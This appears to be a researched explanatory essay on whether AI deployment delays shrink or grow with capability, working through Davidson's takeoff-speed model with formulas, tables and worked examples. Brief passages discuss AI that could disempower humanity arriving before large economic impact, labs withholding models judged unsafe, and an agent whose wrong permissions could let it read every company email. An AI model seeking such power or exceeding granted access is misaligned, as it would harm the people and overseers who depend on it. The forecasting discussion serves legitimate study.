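# Whether Deployment Delays Shrink or Grow as AI Becomes More Capable, and What That Does to Takeoff Speed

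## What are deployment delays, and what is AI takeoff speed?

An AI system may be able to do a piece of work long before anyone uses it for that work. Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, held models far more powerful than any they had released to the public. The report relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models, a "research" version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

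A *deployment delay*, which some writers call a lag, is the time between developing an AI system that can do a task and having AI do that task in practice. *AI takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. Deployment delays affect takeoff speed because they add time between AI gaining an ability and that ability changing the world. If delays shrink as AI becomes more capable, its effects grow faster than its abilities, and if delays lengthen, its effects grow more slowly.

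A deployment delay is measured for a task, not for a particular model. Suppose a company shows that its model can draft a certain kind of contract, and law firms start using AI to draft such contracts two years later. The deployment delay for that task is two years, even if the firms use a newer model. The delay can also differ between organizations. A developer may use its own model to write code within days, while hospitals wait years for a similar one.

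### The stages of a delay

After a model is finished, several things have to happen before its effects show up in statistics. The developer first uses the model internally, then gives outsiders access. Outsiders adopt it and rearrange their work around it, and eventually output or employment changes enough for economists to notice.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon went through the early part of this sequence in autumn 2026. Google announced the model on its blog on 30 September as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Access began with a very limited group of testers who worked on cybersecurity defence (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, firms, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, in a second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google Cloud announced general availability for its business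 customers on 27 October (the Brazilian news site JC, 2026, *Google Cloud anuncia Disponibilidade Geral do Gemini 4 Argon*).

So thirteen days passed between the announcement and general access. The *release delay*, the time between having a working model and giving outsiders access to it, also includes however long Google had the model before announcing it. Google's own engineers were using Argon too, which is *internal deployment*, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it. Code submissions by AI agents rose more than 35% among engineers who used the model, according to the company's figures in JC. In the Chromium browser project, the model took weeks to restructure hundreds of files in a code base of 40 million lines. Because that work took weeks and was reported two weeks after the model opened to the public, it probably began before the opening.

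The *adoption delay* is the time between outsiders getting access to a model and its widespread productive use. Argon's had barely begun by the end of October. The software company Figma had built the model into one of its design tools, and ServiceNow, which sells software for running businesses, found that Argon succeeded at about 20% more corporate tasks on a benchmark than an earlier Gemini model did. These are signs that adoption has begun, but they are not evidence that Figma's or ServiceNow's customers have changed how they work, and a few weeks would be very little time for that.

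The last stages can take far longer than the first. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after the first adoption. (Language models drafted most of this RAND review, and the researchers directed and checked it.) They divide the sequence into three broader stages: a capability exists, it is integrated into products and workflows, and society begins to change measurably. They point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the two are forecasting different stages. They also warn against assuming that AI will repeat past delays, because software can reach users almost immediately over the internet.

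### Necessary delay, actual delay and "readily automate"

Some delay is unavoidable, because even an organisation in a hurry has to connect a model to its systems, test it, rewrite procedures and train staff. The *necessary delay* is the shortest delay that would be possible if organisations made deployment a priority. The *actual delay* also includes any time added by caution, regulation, resistance and inattention.

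For example, an insurer might be able to deploy a new model to assess routine claims in eight months if it assigned its best people. But it might first spend two years watching its competitors and another year in talks with its regulator. The necessary delay would then be eight months, and the actual delay would be three years and eight months. A better model might shorten the eight months of work by needing less engineering, or shorten the three years before it starts by making the insurer impatient.

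The distinction comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson uses it in his measure of AI's abilities. He defines AI as able to *readily perform* a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to engineering and workflow, and could make them within one year if they prioritised them. A model that could do the task only after five years of changes to the workplace does not meet this definition.

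AI can *readily automate* a task only if there is also enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone who does the task now. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion emails a day that are as good as theirs.

Davidson builds a scale from this. *20%-AI* could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and *100%-AI* could readily automate all of them. The scale weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. "Cognitive" covers anything a person could in principle do remotely or does with the brain, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench does not. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to labour, so 20%-AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year (100 × ½ × 20%) if organisations deployed it wherever it was profitable.

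The one-year condition limits only the necessary delay, so the actual delay could be any length. For example, 20%-AI could exist while AI does 2% of the work, if every organisation could make the change within a year but hardly any had chosen to.

### How to measure takeoff

Davidson distinguishes two kinds of takeoff because of this gap between what AI could do and what it does. *Capabilities takeoff* is the rise in what AI can do as it approaches and passes human ability. *Impact takeoff* is the rise in AI's actual effect on the world, or on one domain such as the economy, scientific research or military power.

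Davidson's main measure for capabilities is the number of years from 20%-AI to 100%-AI. His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a companion to the report, stresses that this period doesn't directly measure impact, since both endpoints are defined by what AI could readily automate. He concedes that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. A more awkward problem is that nobody can observe these percentages directly. They are quantities in a model, and Davidson hopes they correspond to something meaningful in the world.

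Impact is easier to observe, at least in the economy. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) counts the years it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%, excluding recovery from a war or disaster. Growth has recently been about 3%, so 5% would be clearly faster, and at 20% Davidson expects people to be struggling to keep up with events.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that doesn't need a fixed start and finish. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise if there is an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The idea is that the world would then have several years of large change before change became overwhelming. Davidson restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output takes 24 years to double,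 then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast takeoff and a ratio of 2 or less slow. He estimates from historical data that the four doublings of world output between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and that the five doublings since then all had ratios below 2, so a ratio of 4 would be a sharper acceleration than any in the past nine centuries.

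Davidson grants that output has a weakness as a measure of takeoff speed, because it lags behind AI capabilities. Dangerous capabilities could exist long before economic growth changed. Shortages of machinery and buildings could also limit output, however much thinking AI did.

Davidson recounts that an older definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), took takeoff to be the period from human-level AI to superintelligence. That period starts at about the point where Davidson's ends. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thought there was more disagreement about the time from AI that is below human level, but already hugely consequential, to AI at human level. His best guess for Bostrom's period was less than a year. The two periods are easy to confuse, and Sarma and colleagues describe Davidson's own model as an estimate of the time from human-level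 to superhuman AI.

### Davidson's 2023 forecast

Davidson wanted to know how long the world would have between AI with large economic potential and AI that could replace all human cognitive work. His approach was to treat this as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the extra *effective compute* needed to train 100%-AI, where effective compute means the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that 100%-AI would need 10,000 times as much of it as 20%-AI, or four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight orders plausible. The speed is the rate at which developers increase the effective compute of their largest training run:

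effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

He estimated that rising human investment alone would produce a speed of about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would take 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. When he accounted for bottlenecks more carefully, the estimate rose to about 12 years. He then assumed that AI would automate part of the work of improving algorithms and chips, and part of the wider economy, which pays for the training runs. Because each advance then helped bring about the next, the estimate fell to about 5 years.

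Almost every input was uncertain, so the last step was to vary them all. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023) presents the simulation, which the research group Epoch AI coded and ran with 10,000 random samples of the inputs. The median time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI was 2.9 years. It was lower than 5 partly because the samples allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, and partly because they made a very large distance less likely when 100%-AI is easy to train. Davidson then adjusted the results by eye to account for what the model left out.

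| Percentile | Simulation (years) | Davidson's own forecast (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The medians are nearly the same, even though he changed his forecast considerably. He put more weight on a takeoff of under a year, because AI abilities might jump suddenly, and he lengthened takeoff in general by about 30% to account for frictions in developing and deploying AI.

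Deployment delays are among those frictions, and Davidson lists their absence from the model as a limitation. The simulation assumes that AI starts to speed up research and raise output as soon as it can do a task. This assumption distorts the output figures most. In the median results, world output is doubling every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 2.4 years when it is two years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. Davidson warns that these growth rates are probably too high because the model leaves out deployment delays. The one-year condition in "readily" partly makes up for the omission, since it keeps the necessary delay below a year at both ends of the scale, but it doesn't limit the actual delay.

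His hand adjustment covers ordinary testing and gradual rollout, but not unusually large efforts to slow down. His example of such an effort is developers delaying deployment by more than six months because they fear a catastrophe. That was a remote possibility in 2023, but by November 2026, Mills reports, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models to the public.

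Davidson made his three-year median forecast when AI was less capable. At the time, he took estimates of the AI market of $10 billion to $100 billion as a sign that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. By late 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs, although Mills adds that even the strongest internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

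## How does a shrinking or growing delay change takeoff speed?

Davidson left deployment delays out of his model, but simple arithmetic shows how they would affect takeoff speed. Suppose a company develops 20%-AI in 2030 and 100%-AI in 2033, so capabilities takeoff lasts three years. If organisations take four years to put 20%-AI to work, AI is doing 20% of cognitive tasks in 2034. If they need only two years to put 100%-AI to work, AI is doing all of those tasks in 2035. Impact takeoff then lasts one year, a third as long as capabilities takeoff.

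Each impact date is the date of the capability plus the delay. Subtracting the starting date from the finishing date gives:

impact duration = capabilities duration + (delay at the end − delay at the start)

The table applies this to three cases. The dates and delays are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Delay for 20%-AI (years) | Delay for 100%-AI (years) | AI does 20% of tasks | AI does 100% of tasks | Impact takeoff (years) |
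|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2034 | 2037 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2034 | 2035 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 2032 | 2042 | 10 |

The delay affects the speed of impact takeoff only if it changes. If organisations always took 20 years to deploy AI, it would do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2050 and all of them in 2053, and impact takeoff would still last three years. A long, constant delay gives people more time before takeoff begins, but it doesn't make takeoff more gradual.

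The same relation holds for any part of takeoff. AI's impact rises at 1 ÷ (1 + r) times the speed of its capabilities, where r is the change in the delay, in years, per year of AI progress. Impact therefore rises twice as fast as capabilities if the delay falls by half a year each year, and half as fast if the delay grows by a year each year. When the delay falls from four years to two over a three-year takeoff, r is −⅔ and impact rises three times as fast.

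The gap between the share of tasks AI could do and the share it does can widen even if the delay stays the same. People tend to notice this gap, so they can easily mistake a constant delay for a growing one. Suppose AI could readily automate 5% of tasks in 2028, 20% in 2030 and 100% in 2033, and the delay is always two years. In 2030 AI does 5% of tasks, which is 15 percentage points below its potential. In 2033 it does what it could have done in 2031, or about 47% if progress after 2030 is steady, which is 53 points below its potential. The gap is wider in 2033 because AI gained more abilities in the previous two years than it did between 2028 and 2030, not because organisations became slower.

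### When stronger AI overtakes weaker AI

The formula can also give a negative answer. Suppose 20%-AI takes six years to deploy and 100%-AI takes one. With the same development dates as before, 20%-AI would come into use in 2036 and 100%-AI in 2034, and the formula gives 3 + (1 − 6) = −2 years.

This means that the stronger system comes into use two years before the weaker one would have. Since 100%-AI can do everything that 20%-AI can, nobody has to wait for the weaker system, and AI passes both milestones in 2034. The impact date of a level of ability is therefore the earliest date at which any system of that level *or above* is in use. For a level x:

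impact date of x = the earliest of (development date of y + delay for y), over all levels y at or above x

With this definition, impact takeoff can shrink to zero but can't become negative. In 2034, it would be clear in hindsight that the delay for the first 20% of tasks had been four years rather than six, and the original formula would work again: 3 + (1 − 4) = 0.

A takeoff of exactly zero years is an idealisation, because organisations wouldn't all switch on the same day. AI would do 20% of tasks, then 50%, before it did 100%, and how long that took would depend on how much sooner some organisations switched than others. A single delay for each level doesn't capture those differences.

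In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson connects a similar idea to what he calls the "sonic boom" argument for fast takeoff, which he mentions in one line without explaining. The comparison fits the arithmetic well. An aircraft's noise reaches a listener after a delay that depends on how far away the aircraft is. If the aircraft is flying straight towards the listener faster than sound, every second of flight shortens that delay by more than a second, so the listener hears nothing as it approaches and then hears a boom. AI's impact would arrive similarly if the deployment delay fell by more than a year for every year of progress.

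Davidson argues that automating part of a job is hard because the tasks depend on one another in messy ways and employers have set everything up for one person who knows the full context. An employer who wants AI to do a fifth of the work has to restructure the rest around it, which Davidson says typically takes decades. If AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks in a few years, employers won't have time to do this. They will then use weaker AI only where it needs little restructuring, and AI that can be used this way may be only slightly easier to develop than AI that can do the whole job.

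He counts this as a reason for a faster *capabilities* takeoff, which follows from the one-year limit in his definition of "readily automate". Suppose AI that can do 20% of tasks after long restructuring exists in 2027, AI that can do them after one year of changes exists in 2030, and 100%-AI exists in 2033. Organisations take one year each to deploy the 2030 and 2033 systems, and do so before anyone has finished restructuring for the 2027 one. So AI does 20% of tasks in 2031 and 100% in 2034, and impact takeoff lasts three years.

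If the clock starts in 2027, capabilities takeoff lasts six years and the delay falls from four years to one, so impact takeoff is 6 + (1 − 4) = 3 years. Davidson's definition starts the clock in 2030, which gives a three-year capabilities takeoff and a constant one-year delay, so impact takeoff is again 3 + (1 − 1) = 3 years. Both calculations are correct, but subtracting the three-year fall in the delay from the three-year capabilities takeoff would count the fall twice and give an impact takeoff of zero.

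### Davidson's three years and ten years

Since "readily automate" rules out a long necessary delay, a long actual delay has to come mostly from organisations that could deploy AI sooner but don't. Davidson weakly expects impact takeoff to be slower than capabilities takeoff if people manage to align AI with human intentions. His reasons include the usual slowness of new technologies, resistance from workers and organisations, and caution. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates about three years from 20%-AI to 100%-AI, and about ten years from AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks to AI doing more than 95% of them.

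For takeoff to last ten years instead of three, the delay must grow by roughly seven years. It might grow from two years to nine, as in the table, or from five to twelve, because the estimate determines only the difference. The increase is probably a little more than seven years, since AI could readily automate 95% of tasks some time before it could automate 100%.

Both figures are judgements, and Davidson says he isn't confident about them. The three-year figure matches the median of his simulation, but the ten-year figure has no such support. He also expects the gap to vary between fields. He thinks impact takeoff will match capabilities takeoff fairly closely within AI research, which matters because AI research determines how fast capabilities improve.

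### How delays slow AI development itself

So far, deployment has had no effect on how long capabilities takeoff lasts. But developers use AI to help develop better AI, and if they are slow to start using a new system in their research, its successor arrives later.

Davidson expects a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute between 20%-AI and 100%-AI, or four tenfold steps. Suppose developers move through the first step at a rate of 0.5 steps a year, and the AI they have at the end of each step speeds up the next, to 0.75, then 1.25 and finally 2.5 steps a year. The four steps take 2, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.4 years, or 4.5 years in total.

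Now suppose that developers take a year to put each new system to use in their research. They still finish the first step after two years, but they continue at the old speed for another year, so the second step takes 1.7 years. The third takes 1.2 years and the fourth takes 0.8, for a total of 5.7 years. Developers reach 100%-AI before they start using the system that would have given them the last increase in speed, to 2.5 steps a year.

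| Delay before developers use each new system in research | Capabilities takeoff (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| One year | 5.7 |
| Two years | 6.4 |
| They never use it | 8.0 |

The delay might also shrink during takeoff. If developers take two years to start using the first new system, one year for the next and no time for the last, takeoff lasts 5.6 years, almost the same as with a constant delay of one year. But the early part of takeoff is slower and the end is more abrupt, with the final step taking 0.4 years instead of 0.8.

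The eight years in the last row match Davidson's simple estimate for a takeoff without automation. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, he describes that estimate as roughly how fast takeoff would be if people used AI only for demonstrations and never deployed it. He also gives a short calculation of how much difference deployment makes. Let x be the share of the way to full automation that remains, so x falls from 1 to 0. If AI doesn't help, progress has a constant speed of 1, and the last 80% of the distance takes 0.8 units of time. If AI does help, the speed is 1/x, which rises as x falls, and the last 80% takes 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32 units. Takeoff is then 2.5 times as fast (0.8 ÷ 0.32), about what his full simulation found. With a deployment delay, the speed would depend on an earlier, larger x, so part of this gain would disappear.

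Davidson's simulations also give a rough upper limit on how much delays could slow capabilities. *Takeoff speeds report* compares runs in which AI automates tasks with runs in which it never does. In the central scenario, takeoff lasted 5.0 years with automation and 14.0 without it. With inputs that favour a fast takeoff, it lasted 0.4 and 0.9 years, and with inputs that favour a slow one, 27.0 and 46.5. The longer figure in each pair is roughly a ceiling because human researchers would keep improving AI even if nobody ever deployed it.

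The effect of a delay depends on where in AI development it occurs. Developers can run a better algorithm on their existing computers immediately, but a better chip has to be manufactured first, which sometimes requires new factory equipment. Davidson's model includes the time it takes to manufacture chips and an optional delay between designing a chip and starting to produce it. He thinks deployment delays could be long enough for human-level AI to arrive before weaker AI has done much to improve hardware.

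Slow deployment in the wider economy can also hold back AI development, because the economy pays for the training runs. This effect looks fairly small in Davidson's model. If AI raises growth in world output from 3% a year to 5%, global spending on AI computing grows by 24% a year instead of 22%. By comparison, he guesses that by the time 20%-AI exists, AI will have multiplied the speed of AI research by 1.3 on conservative assumptions and by 1.8 on somewhat aggressive ones. Delaying the use of AI for research by a year at that point would set developers back by 0.3 to 0.8 years of progress at the original speed. Impressive demonstrations could also persuade investors to spend more before AI is widely deployed. In the model, they start to do so once AI *could* readily automate about 6% of tasks.

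Delays would matter far more if AI progress depended on widespread use. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that each round of AI progress will have to wait until people have widely deployed the results of the last one, according to Second Thoughts' essay *Lab vs. Life*. In that case, developers would have to stop for the whole delay after each step instead of just slowing down. With a two-year wait after each of the first three steps, the 4.5-year takeoff in the example would last 10.5 years. A shrinking delay would then speed up both capabilities and impact.

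The essay also notes that people who expect fast progress might reply that developers may be able to improve some sophisticated skills, such as coding, in the lab. An AI that became superhuman at coding might also have picked up general skills that could help it advance in other areas without much feedback. How much deployment delays matter depends largely on this disagreement. If developers can get from 20%-AI to 100%-AI mostly in the lab, the delays that slow capabilities are those inside AI companies and chip factories. If they can't, slow adoption in places like hospitals and law firms also slows capabilities.

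### Why the net effect depends on the measure

Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy lists two corrections for the deployment delays missing from the model. The first makes takeoff slower, because weaker AI would begin to affect research and the economy later than in the model, so human-level AI would arrive later. The second makes takeoff faster, because weaker AI may take longer to deploy than stronger AI.

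He expects a limited slowing effect because he doesn't foresee long delays in AI research or chip production. The one-year limit already accounts for part of the speeding effect, but not for the possibility that better AI will shorten the actual delay towards the necessary one.

That possibility is in some tension with Davidson's estimate that, for aligned AI, the delay grows by about seven years. Both could be true if delays grow on the way to human-level AI and collapse once AI is far beyond it. Davidson allows for this. He expects impact takeoff to be slower than capabilities takeoff overall, with the important exception that most of AI's impact might come quite suddenly after superhuman AI exists.

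Whether delays make takeoff faster or slower on balance depends on which events mark its start and end. Suppose capabilities takeoff would last three years without delays, slow use of AI in research lengthens it to 3.5 years, and the deployment delay in the economy falls from four years to two. Without any delays, all three measures below would give three years.

| Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Calculation | Years |
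|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do 20% of tasks | AI could do 100% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| AI does 20% of tasks | AI does 100% | 3.5 + (2 − 4) | 1.5 |
| AI does 20% of tasks | AI could do 100% | 3.5 − 4 | −0.5 |

Delays have made takeoff slower when it is measured from one capability to another, and faster when it is measured from one impact to another. Takeoff is faster still when measured from an impact to a capability, because the full starting delay is subtracted and no delay is added at the end.

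Davidson's example of this mixed measure is the time from when AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output to when AI could kill everyone if it wanted to. He expects this to be many years shorter than his model predicts, and plausibly negative, meaning that AI this dangerous would exist before AI added that much to the economy. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he puts the chance at about 15% that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year, equivalent to automating roughly 6% of cognitive tasks, when AI that could disempower humanity first exists. Besides deployment delays, his reasons are that capabilities might rise very quickly and that AI companies might focus on building better models instead of selling the ones they have.

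If a government plans to act once AI's economic effects become obvious, deployment delays may leave it less time to do so before it faces dangerous AI, even if the delays slow capability progress a little.

Davidson's adjustment of about 30% for a longer takeoff applies only to capabilities. Open Philanthropy's summary attributes it to delays in using AI for AI research, delays in reassigning people after AI takes over their tasks, and work that the model leaves out, such as gathering data. Davidson doesn't say how much of the 30% comes from each cause. At the 80th percentile, the adjustment accounts for nearly all of the difference between the simulation and his own forecast.

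In the four-step example, a one-year delay in AI research alone made takeoff 25% longer. Davidson's 30% also covers other frictions, so he probably had a shorter research delay in mind. The 30% figure excludes slow deployment in the wider economy, which is why it is so much smaller than the difference between his three-year and ten-year estimates.

### Adding delays to a formal model

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions in Davidson's model, which are equations that calculate output from inputs. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. The inputs are capital, human labour, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity. The simulation moves forward in small time steps and uses the output of each step to calculate how much capital, compute and automation there will be in the next. It has no separate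 stage in which organisations learn to use AI, which is where a deployment delay would go.

A simplified version of the equation for world output appears in *Takeoff speeds report*:

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1 − f)) × C^(0.5f)

Y is output, K is physical capital, L is human labour, C is the labour that AI supplies and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. The model sets f to the share AI *could* do with the available computing power. A modeller could include a two-year deployment delay by setting f to the share AI could do two years earlier.

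Including a deployment delay can change the result a lot. Suppose AI supplies 100 times as much labour as people do and could do half of all cognitive tasks. If it does every task it can, output is 3.2 times (100^0.25) what it would be without AI. If deployment lags by two years, and AI could do only 20% of tasks two years ago, it does only 20% now and output is 1.6 times (100^0.1) the level without AI. Leaving out the delay therefore doubles the estimate of output. The delay is easy to add to the equation, but the modeller then has to choose its length and decide whether it should grow or shrink as AI improves.

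The delay is also only one of many uncertain inputs. The version of the model in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* has a median takeoff of 3.6 years, compared with 2.9 in Davidson's published results. That difference is almost as large as his 30% adjustment.

Some criticism of the model is more about when advanced AI will arrive than how fast takeoff will be. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* gives five independent arguments for later dates than Davidson's, but it doesn't dispute the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Later dates don't necessarily mean a slower takeoff, just as a long but constant delay doesn't. In Davidson's model, though, later dates do tend to come with a slower takeoff, because when human-level AI is harder to develop, the gap between 20%-AI and human-level AI is usually larger.

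Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes a criticism that bears more directly on delays. It argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments limits AI research. Every copy of an automated researcher uses computing power that an AI company could have used for experiments. If the automated researcher's ideas are only as good as those of the best human researchers, the company should run no copies. AI that could do research would then go unused, and an outsider might mistake this for a deployment delay even though the company had lost nothing by waiting.

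In Davidson's model, a shortage of computing power for experiments can slow software progress, so the disagreement is about how severe the shortage is. If Inference Magazine is right, using AI in research a year sooner would save less time than the four-step example suggests, at least until AI has better research ideas than the best people do.

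## Why might delays shrink as AI becomes more capable?

Stronger AI might shorten the necessary delay by leaving organisations less work to do. It might also lead them to start that work sooner, which would bring the actual delay closer to the necessary one.

Suppose an insurance claims office adopts two AI systems. The weak one, available from January 2028, reads a claim form and drafts a summary for the employee handling the claim. The strong one, available from January 2030, handles a claim from the customer's first email to the payment. Developers release each system as soon as it works, so the whole delay is adoption delay. The durations in this example are invented.

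| Stage | Weak system (months) | Strong system (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting before starting | 24 | 6 |
| Contract and security review | 2 | 1 |
| Redesigning the work | 4 | 1 |
| Connecting the system to records and payments | 3 | 1 |
| Testing and approval | 2 | 3 |
| Training staff | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 13 |

The office starts using the weak system in January 2031 and the strong one in February 2031, one month apart, although two years of AI progress separate them (24 + 13 − 36 = 1). The delay falls from 36 months to 13. Of that 23-month reduction, 18 months come from starting sooner and 5 from having less to do. The necessary delay, which is everything except the waiting, falls from 12 months to 7.

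### Taking over a role instead of a step

Delays could be short if AI becomes a *drop-in remote worker* that an employer could put to work like a new employee who works from home. Companies already have accounts, managers and meetings for remote staff, so they could give the AI an existing role without redesigning the work around it. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought such AI would become possible once models could take in enough background to learn a particular job, reason for longer and use a computer as people do.

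In the claims office, redesign takes four months for the weak system because it does only one step of a job, which is the problem Davidson raised with partial automation. Someone has to send it the form, check the summary and decide what to do when it misses an exclusion in the policy. The employee used to learn the details of a claim by reading the form, and now has to phone the customer without knowing them. This problem is common, since Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2018), who found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but fully automate few of them. The strong system handles the whole claim, so the office mostly has to decide which claims to give it.

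Economies have taken decades to absorb new machines, but an employer can absorb a skilled immigrant in weeks, because the immigrant works out what the job needs. People who expect short delays think advanced AI will be more like the immigrant. A commenter on the post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* argues that economists ignore this possibility because they don't expect AI to have the abilities or dispositions it would need to look for jobs or start businesses independently, not because they mistake such AI for an ordinary machine. If so, the two sides disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about how employers would respond.

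The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a similar split in the debate over jobs. It places Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, among those who expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably within five to ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu is among those who expect it to take longer, because of AI's brittleness, its trouble learning on the job, unusual cases and friction within organisations.

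Some products already resemble the drop-in worker. Daniel Miessler's *I Think AGI Just Happened* describes Anthropic's Claude Tag, an AI agent that works in a team's existing messaging channels. Anthropic tells customers to brief it "like a capable new hire". Miessler compares its importance for replacing workers to that of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Customers have less to redesign, but they still have to connect it to their code, documents, data, monitoring and support tickets when they install it.

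In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, say they are "extremely skeptical" of drop-in replacements. They argue that even very general AI has to become useful one field at a time, through products that suit each field. As one example, they noted that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, although the task seems trivial. That example dated quickly. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a paper on why organisations are difficult settings for AI, mentions that recent personal agents book flights. But booking a flight is a small task with a clear result, so it is weak evidence about whether AI can do a whole job.

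A drop-in worker also has to notice and fix its own mistakes. If an employee has to check every step, the office still has to redesign the work around a tool. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Developers have released stronger models since then, and error recovery is one of the abilities that would most reduce the need for redesign.

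Even a reliable AI system may leave one step undone. Suppose a claim for storm damage takes 20 days, including 12 waiting for a surveyor to inspect the house. If AI does everything else instantly, the claim still takes 12 days. Economists call this an O-ring problem, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The economist Tyler Cowen uses the idea in *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* to argue that even superintelligent machines would raise productivity less than people expect, except in specialised calculations that don't require working with humans. More general systems benefit from this exception because they can run a whole process with fewer handovers to people. But generality helps little when the remaining step is physical or the law requires a person to do it.

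### AI that does the integration

Connecting an AI system to a company's software is mostly cognitive work. A capable model could read the documentation for the claims database, write the *connectors* (small programs that pass data between systems) and convert old records into a usable format. It could also write a guide for staff and answer their questions. In the example, this cuts the time to connect the system from three months to one. Sarma and colleagues list this as one argument for rapid adoption, noting that very capable systems might adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems.

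The effect could be larger across an industry than in one office, because engineers who can do this work are scarce. The newsletter The State of AI argues that an AI company with several hundred engineers working inside its customers' businesses will win contracts from a rival with slightly better benchmark scores. A supplier with 300 such engineers can complete 400 installations a year if each one needs three engineers for three months. If AI reduces the work to one engineer for one month, the supplier can complete 3,600 a year, and customers wait much less time for their installations to start.

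Once a strong model exists, engineers can use it to install older and cheaper AI systems as well as the model itself. This would shorten delays for many tasks at once, including tasks that AI had been able to do for years.

AI can't settle questions of authority so easily. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (2026), a paper about software engineering with AI agents, describes a common failure. A company adds a promising tool to a process that has no clear owner or agreed way to sign off on results, and the tool creates confusion. The paper recommends written procedures, role definitions and review points. AI could draft all of these in an afternoon, but managers would still have to agree on them. A better draft won't resolve the dispute if the fraud team and the claims manager both want the final say on suspicious claims.

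Using more AI agents doesn't remove this difficulty either. *Harder Than the Task* argues that a group of agents with different roles and knowledge is itself an organisation, which must work out who knows what, who can overrule whom and who can approve decisions.

The AI also needs access before it can connect anything. The blogger daveshap points out that most companies lack the infrastructure to manage "non-human" identities with access to sensitive data. An agent with the wrong permissions could read every email on a company's server. So even if a model can write connectors quickly, the person who grants it database access has good reason to be careful.

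### Faster testing and paperwork

Developers and their customers both test a system, so AI that speeds up testing could shorten both the release delay and the adoption delay. In the claims office, a model could invent thousands of difficult claims, run them through the new system alongside old ones, and compare the results with what experienced staff decided. It could then write the documents the regulator wants.

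In the example, the testing stage still grows from two months to three because the office has more to check. The weak system only writes summaries, whereas the strong one can refuse claims and pay out money. Without AI's help, testing the strong system would take five months: three for simulated cases and documents, and two for a trial with real customers. AI cuts the first part to one month but doesn't shorten the trial.

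```
without AI's help: 3 + 2 = 5 months
with AI's help:    1 + 2 = 3 months
```

The two-month trial would remain even if analysis were infinitely fast, because the office needs to know how many customers appeal against the system's decisions and how many win, and it can't find out before they appeal. A chess program can improve overnight by playing against itself because the rules of chess contain everything it needs, but the office has no such simulation of its customers.

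In some industries, more testing may not be enough. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reviews research on software inside machinery, where safety-critical uses require decisions that engineers can trace and deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. If an AI agent responds differently to the same input each time, more documentation from another AI doesn't make it deterministic. Regulators may also distrust a safety report written by the system under review or by a closely related one.

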